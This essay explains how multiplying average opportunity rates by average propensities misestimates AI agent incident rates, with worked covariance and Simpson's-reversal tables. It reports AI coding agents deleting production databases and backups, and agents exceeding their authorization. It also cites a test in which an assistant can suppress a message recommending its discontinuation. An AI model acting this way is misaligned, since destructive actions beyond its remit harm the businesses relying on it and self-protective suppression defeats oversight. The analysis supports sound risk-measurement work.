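# Why multiplying an average opportunity rate by an average propensity misestimates AI agent risk

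## How an agent's incident rate is split into opportunities and propensity

An AI agent's incident rate is the share of its runs in which it takes a specified harmful action, such as deleting data a business depends on. Developers, customers and regulators want to know this rate before an agent goes into wide use, but for serious harms they can almost never observe it directly. They can instead estimate it by multiplying the opportunity rate by the propensity. The opportunity rate is the share of runs in which the agent could take the action, and the propensity is the share of those runs in which it does. Both are averages over many kinds of work, users and settings, and this averaging can make their product a poor estimate of the incident rate.

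An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. A chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas a coding agent told to "fix the failing login test" reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and carries on until the test passes or it gives up. The commands it can run are often able to affect much more than the task requires.

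On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, along with the backups, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was the live one that held customers' records. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. Fortune (2025) reported a similar incident the year before, in which an agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything.

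Whether a lost database is a *serious* incident depends on the definition. The EU AI Act's definition, quoted in a client alert by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers deaths, serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law and "serious harm to property or the environment". The firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The OECD's definition, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) reproduces, includes harm to property with no threshold of seriousness, and separately defines a "hazard" as something that could plausibly lead to an incident. A graded scale is easier to use for measurement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades the actions of the company's own coding agent from 0, a fully reversible change in the local workspace, to 10, irreversible harm to a whole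 company. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7. An evaluator can set a threshold on such a scale and count the actions above it. From here on, the example is an agent deleting production data that nobody asked it to delete.

### Why testers cannot simply count incidents

An *episode* is one run of an agent on one task, from instruction to finish. Suppose that a company's developers start 100,000 episodes a month, and that in two of them the agent wipes production data. The *incident rate*, the share of episodes in which the agent takes the harmful action, is then one in 50,000. (The figures are invented, and chosen to be easy to work with.)

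Suppose the company tries to estimate this rate in advance by running the agent on 3,000 ordinary tasks in a sealed-off copy of its systems. There is a 94% chance that it sees no deletions, and that result would give it only an upper limit on the rate. *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on estimating how many records in a large collection match a description, sets out the reasoning: if a fraction r of cases match, n independent draws all miss with probability (1−r)^n, and the highest rate that still leaves a 10% chance of an empty sample is about 2.3 divided by n. For 3,000 runs without a deletion, that limit is roughly one in 1,300, nearly forty times the true rate. Lowering it to one in 50,000 would take about 115,000 runs without a deletion, and this agent would have only a one in ten chance of completing them all without one. The warning against reading zero events as zero risk is an old one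 in medicine, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the seminal discussion.

The same arithmetic weakens claims of improvement. Suppose a developer wants to show that a new version has halved a harm rate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a clean result on 520 test prompts reduces the odds that the old rate still applies to 77% of their earlier value. By the paper's formula, cutting those odds to a tenth would take about 4,600 clean prompts, or about 460,000 if both rates were a hundred times lower.

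Test sets are far smaller than that. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical ones at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions daily. Developers can get much larger samples by replay, which means running a new model on the recorded beginnings of real episodes or conversations, but there is also a limit to how rare a failure replay can measure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts that limit at about one in 200,000 messages for the company's own method, and says that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million-sample run.

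Past incidents don't supply a rate either. Reports of the PocketOS and Replit incidents don't include the number of episodes in which a coding agent had the same access and left the database alone. Catalogues of incidents also depend on how cases come to light. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records, of which 184 (38%) involve actual harm. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of failures in the wild or safety failures, but in only 5 of the 285 records of responsible disclosures and research demonstrations. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations, the 38% would fall without any agent becoming safer.

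### Measuring the two parts separately

Evaluators therefore measure the parts of the chain of events separately instead of waiting for the whole chain to occur. An *opportunity* is a point in an episode at which the specified harmful action is available to the agent. In the example, the agent has an opportunity when it is working in a terminal with stored credentials that allow it to delete the production database. An episode spent restyling a web page on a laptop without those credentials contains no opportunity, however badly the agent behaves. The *opportunity rate* is the share of episodes that contain an opportunity, say 2,000 of the company's 100,000, or 2%. *Propensity* is the probability that the agent takes the harmful action, given an opportunity. With two deletions in those 2,000 episodes, the propensity is one in 1,000. Multiplying 2% by one in 1,000 gives the incident rate of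 one in 50,000.

(An episode may contain several such points. The simplest convention counts the episode once, and propensity then means the chance that the agent takes the action at any of them.)

Splitting the rate makes testing more efficient because testers can include the credentials in every run, instead of spending 98% of their runs on episodes where nothing could have gone wrong. At a propensity of one in 1,000, the same 3,000 runs would then produce three deletions on average, and would produce none only about 5% of the time. The opportunity rate comes from usage records, which are useful even if no harm has ever happened because they can show that the agent held the credentials, whether or not it used them.

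Propensity is distinct from capability. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a model can complete and propensities as the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them. Any useful coding agent can delete a database, but the incident rate depends on how often it does so unasked.

The opportunity rate and the propensity are both hard to get in the form the multiplication needs. For the opportunity rate, the problem is often the unit. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used a model to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running one command) from Anthropic's programming interface, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. That figure counts irreversible actions the agents took, most of them presumably wanted, and it is a share of calls rather than episodes. If irreversible calls were spread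 evenly, about a third of 50-call episodes would contain at least one. If they cluster in a few deployments, the share of episodes is far smaller. Anthropic could not tell which was the case because it had no reliable way to group the calls into sessions.

Staging an opportunity is not enough to measure propensity. In *Propensity Inference*, a study led from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 test environments, each of which gives a model an opening to do something its users would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that sorts workplace messages for a chief executive can suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. They collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. Their first versions of the tests typically produced no cases of the behaviour, so they modified the tests until some appeared. They acknowledge that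 a scene tuned to provoke a behaviour reveals little about the absolute rate at which it occurs elsewhere, which is one reason they study how the rate changes as they vary the conditions. Multiplying opportunities by propensity, however, requires the absolute rate.

### Strata, episode mix and permission levels

Three more terms describe how a company's episodes differ. The *permission level* is what the agent may do without asking a person, and it ranges from asking before every action to full access. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers manual approval of each action, an "auto mode" in which an automated classifier blocks commands that look destructive, and a mode that bypasses the permission checks. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Permission levels can affect either opportunities or propensity. An agent without credentials for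 the production database has no opportunity to delete it. If it has credentials but must ask first, it still has the opportunity, but a person can stop the attempt before any data is lost.

A *stratum* is a group of similar episodes, defined by task type, user population, permission level or some combination. In the example company, one stratum might be database maintenance by senior engineers with full access, and another might be interface edits by new staff who approve each command. The *episode mix* is the share of all episodes in each stratum. The maintenance work might make up 3% of episodes and the interface edits 60%, with other work making up the rest.

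The mix of episodes can change even if the agent does not. This can happen when a firm hires junior engineers, or when its engineers start trusting the tool with migrations. The vendor can also change the mix. For example, Anthropic announced that from August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans would run in auto mode by default, which shifts many episodes from one permission level to another within days.

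### Multiplying the parts in recent work

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) gives a clear recent example of this multiplication, applied to a related problem. It proposes a "Bayesian" framework, meaning that an organisation can update the probabilities as incident data arrive. In this framework, the expected loss per decision is the probability that the system fails, times the probability that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation, times the average cost of a harm.

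Their worked example is a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month with a system that fails on 3% of them. Under nearly full automation, 85% of failures go through unchecked, and each resulting harm costs $50,000 on average. The expected loss is $1,275 per application, with 25.5 harms a month. If humans review approvals above $10,000, they assume that only 15% of failures get through, which lowers the expected loss to $225 per application and the harms to 4.5 a month. The failure rate and the share of failures that get through are only analogous to opportunity rate and propensity, because a failure is something the system has already done wrong, whereas an opportunity is a chance to do wrong. The calculation still has the same form and the same difficulty.

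The share of failures that get past review depends on the size of the loans they occur on. Reviewers can catch 85% of all failures only if at least 85% occur on loans above the $10,000 threshold. If failures cluster among small loans, which need no review, far more than 15% get through, even if the overall failure rate is still 3% and the reviewers are as careful as before. The formula accounts for this only if someone measures the 15% on the lender's actual failures.

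Srivastava and Sah explicitly assume that the failure probability does not depend on the level of automation. They acknowledge that this might not hold, because highly automated systems may be tested more rigorously, or may handle larger volumes and so run into more unusual cases. They also write that high automation may itself have discouraged testing at Knight Capital, the trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software deployment. They offer no data on whether the assumption holds in practice and leave that to future work. They run the formula backwards on Knight Capital and get a failure probability of 0.98 per deployment, but this doesn't help much in testing the assumption, since it rests on one event that they picked because it went wrong.

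### Whose average?

Multiplying averages would be mostly harmless if an agent had one fixed propensity, but the evidence suggests that propensity varies with the situation. Järviniemi and colleagues found large effects on unsanctioned behaviour from stated goals, conflicts between the AI's goals and those of the people around it, and instructions to act independently or to consult someone first. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which gave agents deliberately vague instructions for managing software infrastructure, is the closest study to the database example. One combination of agent software and model went ahead and acted in 83.0% of runs, while systems built on the Haiku model did so in about 48%. How much damage a command could do made almost no difference (65.5% against 64.0%). Acting on a vague instruction is not yet harm, but it is the step before it. *Intent Drift at SME Scale*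 (2026), which looked at small and medium-sized firms, concludes that the choice of model mattered far less than how the firm had configured the deployment.

Current measures mostly hide this variation. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes current propensity indicators as mostly just aggregates of a tendency. Jones and colleagues found that risk often concentrates in the few queries most likely to elicit the behaviour, and an aggregate conceals this. Anthropic's usage figures show that most agent actions are low-risk, but the company notes that such averages can obscure the deployments where risk and autonomy are both high.

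An opportunity rate from usage logs is an average over whatever tasks, users and permission levels the logs contain, while a propensity from staged tests is an average over the scenes that testers chose to build. Even if both averages covered the same mix of episodes, their product would differ from the true incident rate by the covariance of the two factors, which measures how much they rise and fall together from one type of episode to the next. For the example company, the true rate would depend heavily on whether the agent is most careless in the 2,000 episodes with deletion rights.

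## Why the product of two averages misses the true rate

Suppose the example company sorts its 100,000 monthly episodes by permission level. In ask-first episodes, the agent needs a person's approval for every action. In auto-edit episodes, it changes files freely but asks before it does anything else. In full-access episodes, it never asks. The table gives a separate opportunity rate and propensity for each level instead of the company-wide averages. The figures are again invented.

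| Permission level | Share of episodes | Opportunity rate | Propensity | Opportunities per 100,000 episodes | Deletions per 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-first | 70% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 70 | 0.35 |
| Auto-edit | 25% | 1% | 1% | 250 | 2.5 |
| Full access | 5% | 20% | 4% | 1,000 | 40 |
| All episodes | 100% | 1.32% | | 1,320 | 42.85 |

The true incident rate is 42.9 deletions per 100,000 episodes, the total of the last column. Episodes with full access make up 5% of all episodes and account for 93% of the deletions.

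Company-wide, the average opportunity rate is 1.32%, and the average propensity, with every episode counting equally, is 0.8%. Their product is 10.6 per 100,000, about a quarter of the true rate. Both averages are correct, but 1,000 of the 1,320 opportunities fall in full-access episodes, where the agent is eight times as likely to delete the data as in ask-first episodes. Multiplying the averages treats the opportunities as if they were scattered at random over all the company's episodes, which would put most of them in ask-first episodes.

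### The gap is a covariance

Let w be a stratum's share of all episodes, o its opportunity rate and p its propensity. In each stratum, a fraction o of the episodes contain an opportunity, and the agent takes the harmful action in a fraction p of those. The true incident rate R adds these up over the strata:

R = Σ w·o·p

Now let ō and p̄ be the averages of o and p over all episodes, with the shares w as weights. Any stratum's opportunity rate equals the average plus that stratum's distance from it, so o = ō + (o − ō), and likewise p = p̄ + (p − p̄). Multiplying these two sums gives four terms:

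o·p = ō·p̄ + ō·(p − p̄) + p̄·(o − ō) + (o − ō)·(p − p̄)

Averaging over all episodes removes the two middle terms, because distances from an average always average out to zero. That leaves

R = ō·p̄ + Cov(o, p), where Cov(o, p) = Σ w·(o − ō)·(p − p̄)

The covariance is positive if strata with above-average opportunity rates also tend to have above-average propensities, and negative if they tend to have below-average ones. It exactly equals the true rate minus the product of averages. In the example, ask-first episodes contribute 2.6 per 100,000 to the covariance, which is positive because they are below average on both factors and the product of two negative deviations is positive. Auto-edit episodes contribute −0.2, and full-access episodes contribute 29.9. Adding the total of 32.3 to the product of averages, 10.6, gives the true rate of 42.9.

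Risk analysts have long known about this problem. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, gives the example of an explosion that requires both a fuel spill and a spark. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the right answer only if the events are independent, and a single cause, such as a fire or an impact, can make several parts of a system fail at once. Ferson and colleagues complain that analysts often assume independence merely because they have no evidence about the dependence either way.

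The longest dispute concerned a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security used to rank terrorist threats, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) argued that one of the formula's faults is that it does not adjust for correlations among the three factors. A National Research Council committee agreed in its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) that the product was inadequate for estimating terrorism risk, because the factors are not typically independent. But the committee judged the department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes, which use the same product, to be close to the state of the art. Part of the reason is that flood engineers estimate a levee's chance of failing *at a given river height*, so they stratify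 by water level before they multiply.

### How large the gap can be

Dividing the covariance by the product of averages shows what determines its size. The *standard deviation* of a factor is its typical distance from its average, and its *coefficient of variation* (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the average. A CV of 1 means that the factor typically strays from its average by as much as the average itself. The *correlation* r is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which puts it on a scale from −1 to +1. With these definitions the identity becomes

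R = ō·p̄·(1 + r·CVo·CVp)

The expression in brackets is the *bias factor*, the true rate divided by the product of averages. In the example, the opportunity rate has a CV of 3.26, propensity has a CV of 0.96, and their correlation is 0.98, so the bias factor is 4.06.

The product is right if any of the three numbers is zero. For example, an agent with the same propensity everywhere would have a CVp of zero, so uneven opportunities would cause no error. Credit risk shows what happens when both factors vary moderately. A bank's expected loss is the chance that a borrower defaults times the share of the loan the bank then loses. In *Default Recovery Rates in Credit Risk Modeling*, Altman, Resti and Sironi (2003) report evidence from many countries that lenders recover less when defaults rise, and write that most credit models had neglected this link. In another invented example, 1% of loans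 default in good years and the bank loses 30% of each, while in equally common bad years the figures are 5% and 60%. Multiplying the averages gives a loss of 1.35%, but the true average is 1.65%, so the bias factor is 1.22. Banks take a gap of that kind seriously, and the gap in the agent example is much larger because opportunities are much more uneven than default rates.

The size of the error therefore depends largely on how unevenly opportunities are spread across episodes in real deployments. If all opportunities fell in one group of episodes and were equally common within it, CVo would be about 4.4 if the group made up 5% of episodes and about 9.9 if it made up 1%. In the tool-call measurements described earlier, Anthropic could not tell whether irreversible calls cluster in this way. Data on people give some reason to expect that they do. Lerman (2017), in *Computational Social Scientist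 Beware*, notes that traits in practically all social data sets have long-tailed distributions, in which the largest values can exceed the smallest by many orders of magnitude.

Some work on risk assessment suggests that correlations can matter little. Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992), in *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, used normally and lognormally distributed inputs to look for rules of thumb about when an analyst can safely ignore correlations. Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995), in *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment*, found that the choice of input distributions probably affects the result more than including or leaving out correlations. These findings are consistent with the example because the bias factor multiplies the correlation by both CVs, which depend on the input distributions. If both CVs are 0.3, even a correlation of 0.5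 raises the true rate only 4.5% above the product. With the example's CVs, a correlation of 0.1 raises it by 31%.

Ferson and colleagues add that risk analysts usually care more about the tails of a distribution than about its mean, and that people have applied the 1992 paper well beyond its scope. For the average incident rate, the covariance is all an analyst needs to know about the dependence, however complicated it is. The probability of a month with 100 deletions also depends on whether the bad episodes cluster.

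#### What an analyst can say without measuring the covariance

The two averages alone still limit the true rate. The incident rate can be no higher than the smaller of the opportunity rate and the episode-weighted propensity, and no lower than their sum minus one, or zero if that is negative. These are the Fréchet bounds, which Ferson and colleagues recommend when nothing is known about the dependence between two events. With averages of 1.32% and 0.8%, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 800 per 100,000, and the product, 10.6 per 100,000, is near the bottom of that range.

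Knowing the sign of the covariance narrows the range much more in one case than in the other. If the analyst is sure that the covariance is not positive, the true rate lies between zero and the product, 10.6. If the analyst is sure that it is not negative, the true rate lies between 10.6 and 800. The product can exceed the true rate by at most its own value, because a rate can't be negative, but it can fall short by many times that amount.

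Information about the spread helps more. Since r can't exceed 1, the two CVs cap the true rate at 43.5 per 100,000. Better still, an analyst who knows the lowest and highest propensity of any permission level (0.5% and 4%) can multiply each by the opportunity rate to get lower and upper limits of 6.6 and 52.8 per 100,000, without knowing the episode mix.

The correlation often can't reach −1 or +1. Ferson and colleagues give the example of two events with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22, whose correlation can only lie between −0.34 and 0.83. In the agent example, reassigning propensities among episodes, while keeping the same number of episodes at each value, gives correlations between −0.11 and 0.98 and true rates between 6.9 and 42.9. The example is the worst case for its figures, with the highest possible true rate, because its three levels rank in the same order by opportunity rate and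 by propensity.

### Which propensity belongs in the product

The product of the two averages equals the incident rate exactly if the propensity is averaged over opportunities instead of episodes, because the covariance then disappears. By the definition of conditional probability, the incident rate is the probability that an episode contains an opportunity times the probability of the harmful action given an opportunity. Each stratum therefore counts in proportion to its share of the opportunities, w·o/ō, which is 5% for ask-first, 19% for auto-edit and 76% for full access. The opportunity-weighted propensity is 3.25%, and multiplying it by the average opportunity rate of 1.32% gives 42.9 incidents per 100,000 episodes.

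The decomposition from the previous section is sound. The error arises when the propensity is measured on different opportunities from those that the opportunity rate counts. This usually happens when the opportunity rate comes from logs and the propensity comes from a test suite. Every scene in the suite contains an opportunity by design, so the result is a probability given an opportunity, but only for the opportunities that the testers wrote.

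In the example, a suite with the same number of scenes at each permission level gives an equal-weight average propensity of 1.83% and a product of 24.2 per 100,000, a little over half the true rate. A suite of only full-access scenes would give 4% and a product of 52.8, which is too high. The covariance identity requires both averages to be weighted by episode share, so it does not directly describe these errors. For any other average propensity, the bias factor is the opportunity-weighted propensity divided by the average the analyst used, which is 3.25/1.83, or 1.77, for the equal-weight suite.

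Testers rarely choose scenarios to match the opportunities an agent has in ordinary use. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a test of whether agents break policy to take shortcuts, describes two earlier propensity tests as high-stakes. One involves a threat to replace the AI, and the other gives it stand-ins for dangerous tools. Such scenarios can show what a model would do in some situations, but its average propensity across them has no fixed relation to its average propensity across a company's opportunities.

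Swapping the propensities between ask-first and full access changes the true rate but leaves their equal-weight average the same. With the same shares and opportunity rates as before, the agent would now delete data at 4% of opportunities in ask-first episodes, 1% in auto-edit and 0.5% in full access. This could happen if new staff with vague requests approved whatever the agent proposed, while senior engineers gave full access only for well-specified jobs. The true rate is then 10.3 per 100,000 (2.8, 2.5 and 5 from the three levels), but the product of episode-weighted averages is 40.6, almost four times too high.

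| How the propensity is averaged | Original propensities: average | Estimated deletions per 100,000 | Swapped propensities: average | Estimated deletions per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every episode counts equally | 0.80% | 10.6 | 3.08% | 40.6 |
| Every permission level counts equally | 1.83% | 24.2 | 1.83% | 24.2 |
| Every opportunity counts equally (true rate) | 3.25% | 42.9 | 0.78% | 10.3 |

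The balanced test suite gives 24.2 in both companies, although one has four times as many deletions as the other. Running more trials in each scene wouldn't help, because the suite's average is already exact.

The bias from multiplying two averages matters even when other uncertainties are larger. The National Research Council notes that uncertainty by a factor of 3 to 10 or more is not uncommon even in mature risk assessments, and a propensity for rare behaviour may well be that uncertain. A fourfold bias would fit inside such a range. But collecting more test runs reduces only the statistical part of that uncertainty, so bias makes up more of the remaining error as measurements improve. The bias can also differ between two versions of an agent or two periods, which matters for comparisons even where nobody trusts the absolute figure.

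The committee raised a further difficulty that weighting does not solve. It accepted that analysts could in principle estimate properly conditional factors and multiply them, but said that this could not easily represent feedbacks, in which choices affecting one factor influence the others. For example, a company that takes a low incident rate as a sign of safety may give the agent full access in more episodes. The opportunity-weighted propensity it measured last month would then no longer match the current mix of episodes.

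### Why propensity might rise or fall with opportunity

The sign of the covariance depends on which permissions, tasks and users occur together in practice, so arithmetic alone can't determine it. Plausible mechanisms could make it positive or negative.

The most direct reason to expect a positive covariance is that one setting can raise both the opportunity rate and the propensity. Full access gives the agent more credentials, which creates opportunities, and it removes the person who might have refused the command. *DelegationBench* (2026) describes earlier tests in which agents exceeded their authorization in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and agents that asked the user first exceeded it less often. This fits the mechanism, though the models that ask may be more careful in general, in which case making a careless model ask would help less.

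Longer unsupervised runs would have the same effect. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, gives the probability of a harmful action over an episode as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the risk at each consequential step and T is the number of such steps. Suppose h is 0.1% at every step in every episode. For episodes containing an opportunity, the propensity is then 0.5% with 5 consequential steps, 1% with 10 and 4% with 41, as in the first table. The propensity per episode, which the multiplication uses, can therefore rise eightfold with the length of the run while the agent's behaviour at each step stays the same.

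Nagaraj and Lee calculate expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius" (how much the action can reach). They adapt this from the credit formula above, and warn that the factors move together. Under attack, permissions that normally lie unused become active, and a capable attacker also suppresses logs and races the people trying to repair the damage. In finance, this is called wrong-way risk. The paper's numerical parameters are illustrative, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

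Attackers produce positive covariance almost by definition, because they choose when and where to strike. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker whose chance of success varies from day to day and who waits until it is high enough. If the chance is 10% on nine days out of ten and 90% on the tenth, the average is 18%. An attacker who strikes only on the tenth day succeeds on 9% of all days, but multiplying the average chance of an attack (10%) by the average chance of success (18%) gives 1.8%. Similarly, someone who plants malicious instructions for coding agents to read would prefer to reach agents that hold production credentials.

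Most reported harm seems to need no attacker. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, 62 involved no attacker. They rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran five current models on each rebuilt scene and on a matched copy without the hazard blamed in the report. Depending on the model, 18% to 33% of runs on the rebuilt scenes ended in the same mistake as the original incident, compared with at most 1% on the matched copies. In the scene based on the Replit deletion, the project's tests used the live database, and the models wiped its rows in about half of the runs by doing what the task called for. A firm that lets routine tests reach live data gives its agent more opportunities to cause harm and makes them harder to recognise, so its opportunity rate and its propensity would both be high. The measured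 rates come from scenes known to have gone wrong once, so they don't estimate propensities for ordinary work.

The same experiments also suggest how the covariance could be negative. Wang and colleagues tried adding a warning after each tool output that explained what was dangerous and what could happen as a result. All five models did less harm when they saw it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's harm rate fell to 2%. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the danger, harm rates stayed between 83% and 98%. If companies put such warnings mainly in systems where an agent often works near production data, propensity will be lowest where opportunities are most frequent.

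Users may also give more access to safer agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners about how they make permission decisions. In the survey, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant permission when experience or reputation led them to trust the tool or its vendor, and 55.1% said the same about safeguards that limited risky actions. A larger share, 69.2%, said they were less likely to grant permission to delete files. To the extent that this trust is deserved, the agents with the most opportunities will be the least likely to misuse them. But the survey records what people say they do, and an agent that earned trust on easy tasks may be no safer on the harder tasks it is then given.

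Lerman describes a measured case of this negative relation in people. Twitter users who follow many accounts see a given item more often but are less likely to pass it on, because they are overloaded. Multiplying average exposure by average responsiveness would therefore overstate how much gets shared. Agents don't get tired from reading many messages, so the mechanism does not carry over to them, but the case shows that frequent exposure and low response can go together strongly enough to distort an estimate based on averages.

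### What stratifying removes and what it leaves

Several of these mechanisms can operate in one company at the same time. Permission level might push the covariance up while user experience pushes it down. An analyst who stratifies by permission level alone will correct for one and miss the other, and the *law of total covariance* shows what remains. For any way of dividing episodes into strata,

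Cov(o, p) = (average covariance within the strata) + (covariance between the strata's averages)

If the analyst estimates o and p separately for each permission level, multiplies them within each level and adds up the results, the second term disappears. The first term remains because each level's o and p are still averages.

Suppose that the full-access episodes are of two kinds. Half are database maintenance, with an opportunity rate of 36% and a propensity of 6%, and half are everything else, with 4% and 2%. The averages for the level are still 20% and 4%, so the first table would not change. But 1.12% of full-access episodes now end in a deletion instead of 0.8%, which adds 16 deletions per 100,000 company episodes. The true rate is now 58.9 per 100,000, while stratifying by permission level still gives 42.9, which is much closer than 10.6 but more than a quarter too low. The analyst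 could fix this by splitting the level by task type. Alternatively, the testers could measure propensity on a representative sample of the level's actual opportunities, which would give 5.6% and the right rate without any further split. This second fix works even when nobody knows which variable to split by.

The law also shows which variables are worth stratifying by. The between-strata term is zero if the strata have equal average opportunity rates or equal average propensities. Suppose that half the company's episodes are in Python and half in Java, that 1.32% of episodes in each language contain an opportunity to delete data, and that the agent does so at 1% of opportunities in Python and 3% in Java. The stratified sum and the product of averages are then both 26.4 per 100,000. A developer would want to know about the threefold difference in propensity, but it has no effect on the bias.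 A variable affects the bias only if it predicts both the opportunity rate and the propensity.

Once an analyst has divided the data into strata, a further variable matters only if it predicts both opportunity and propensity within those strata. User experience might show no relation to either across the company and still predict both among users with full access, if the experienced engineers in that group take on more migrations and also write clearer instructions. The company-wide figures could hide this relation if it ran the other way among ask-first users, and a search through the logs one variable at a time would miss it.

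Splitting by every plausible variable would leave too few test runs in each stratum. Three permission levels, five task types and four user groups make 60 strata, so 3,000 runs spread evenly would give each one 50. At a propensity of 1%, a stratum would then show no deletions about 60% of the time. Mosleh and Bier (1992) argue in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation* that the extent of a decomposition and the way an analyst recombines its parts can both significantly change the estimate, and that a poorly chosen decomposition can be badly inaccurate. The case for splitting by permission level is stronger than for most variables, because the setting plausibly affects both the credentials an agent holds and whether anyone checks what it does with them.

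## Why a safer agent can show a higher incident rate

Suppose the vendor of the example company's agent releases a new version with extra safety training. At every permission level, the training makes the agent 10% less likely to delete production data when it has the opportunity. Over the same weeks, the company's engineers start giving the agent broad permissions more often. Ask-first episodes fall from 70% of the total to 55%, while auto-edit episodes rise from 25% to 30% and full-access episodes from 5% to 15%. The opportunity rate at each level stays the same.

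| Permission level | Share of episodes, before → after | Propensity, before → after | Opportunities per 100,000 episodes | Deletions per 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-first | 70% → 55% | 0.5% → 0.45% | 70 → 55 | 0.35 → 0.25 |
| Auto-edit | 25% → 30% | 1% → 0.9% | 250 → 300 | 2.5 → 2.7 |
| Full access | 5% → 15% | 4% → 3.6% | 1,000 → 3,000 | 40 → 108 |
| All episodes | 100% | 3.25% → 3.31% | 1,320 → 3,355 | 42.9 → 110.9 |

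The incident rate rises from 42.9 to 110.9 deletions per 100,000 episodes, so a manager who compared only these totals would wrongly conclude that the safety training had backfired. Dividing deletions by opportunities doesn't correct the mistake, because the result, the opportunity-weighted propensity (*pooled* propensity for short), also rises, from 3.25% to 3.31%. It rises because full-access episodes, where the agent is still most likely to delete data, held 76% of the opportunities before the release and hold 89% after it.

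The opposite mistake, judging a less safe agent to be safer, is easier to miss because people have little reason to investigate a falling incident rate. Suppose instead that the new version is 10% *more* likely to delete data at every permission level, and that the company has just tightened its rules, so the mix moves to 85% ask-first, 13% auto-edit and 2% full access. The incident rate falls from 42.9 to 19.5 per 100,000, and the pooled propensity falls to 3.17%. If the company later relaxed its rules and returned to the old mix, the new version would delete data in 47.1 episodes per 100,000, compared with 42.9 before the release.

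### Simpson's reversal

A Simpson's reversal is a difference that holds in every subgroup and changes sign when the subgroups are pooled. It is named after Simpson (1951), whose paper *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables* uses made-up figures for a medical treatment. Among men, 8 of 13 treated patients survive and 4 of 7 untreated ones (62% against 57%). Among women, 12 of 27 treated patients survive and 2 of 5 untreated ones (44% against 40%). The treatment helps both sexes, yet in the pooled data half of each group survives. This happens because about two-thirds of the treated patients are women, while most of the untreated patients are men, and women in these data survive less often whether or not they are treated.

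In Simpson's own example, the difference vanishes rather than reverses. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) traces vanishing differences to Karl Pearson and Udny Yule around 1900, and the first full reversal to Cohen and Nagel in 1934. In Pearl's illustration, 50% of patients who took a drug recovered, against 40% of those who did not. Among men, the rates were 60% with the drug and 70% without, and among women, 20% and 30%. The drug has the higher overall rate because men recovered more often than women and were also more likely to take it.

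For a reversal to occur, the mix of groups must change along with the thing being compared, and the outcome must differ between groups. *Can you Trust the Trend?* (Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman, 2018) derives these conditions for trends in social data. In the company's case, the mix of permission levels changed between the two versions, and deletions are far more common at some levels than at others. If the mix had stayed the same, or deletions had been equally common at every level, the 10% improvement would have shown up in the totals.

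The more rates differ between permission levels, the more improvement a change of mix can hide. A pooled rate always lies between the lowest and highest rates of its strata (*Simpson's Paradox*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). The old pooled propensity was 3.25%, and the highest propensity at any level was 4%. Had the training cut propensity by 19% or more at every level, even full-access propensity would have been below 3.25%, and no change of mix could have raised the pooled figure. The incident rate differs much more between levels because opportunities and propensity both rise with permission. Full-access episodes ended in a deletion 800 times per 100,000 and ask-first episodes 0.5 times, a ratio of 1,600 to one. To rule out a rise in the incident rate, the training would have had to cut propensity by about 95%, which is more than is realistic.

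A small shift toward full access can hide a modest improvement in propensity. If six episodes in every thousand move from ask-first to full access, and nothing else about the mix changes, the total incident rate no longer shows the 10% improvement. If the training had halved propensity, an increase in full access from 5% of episodes to a little over 10% would have hidden the improvement.

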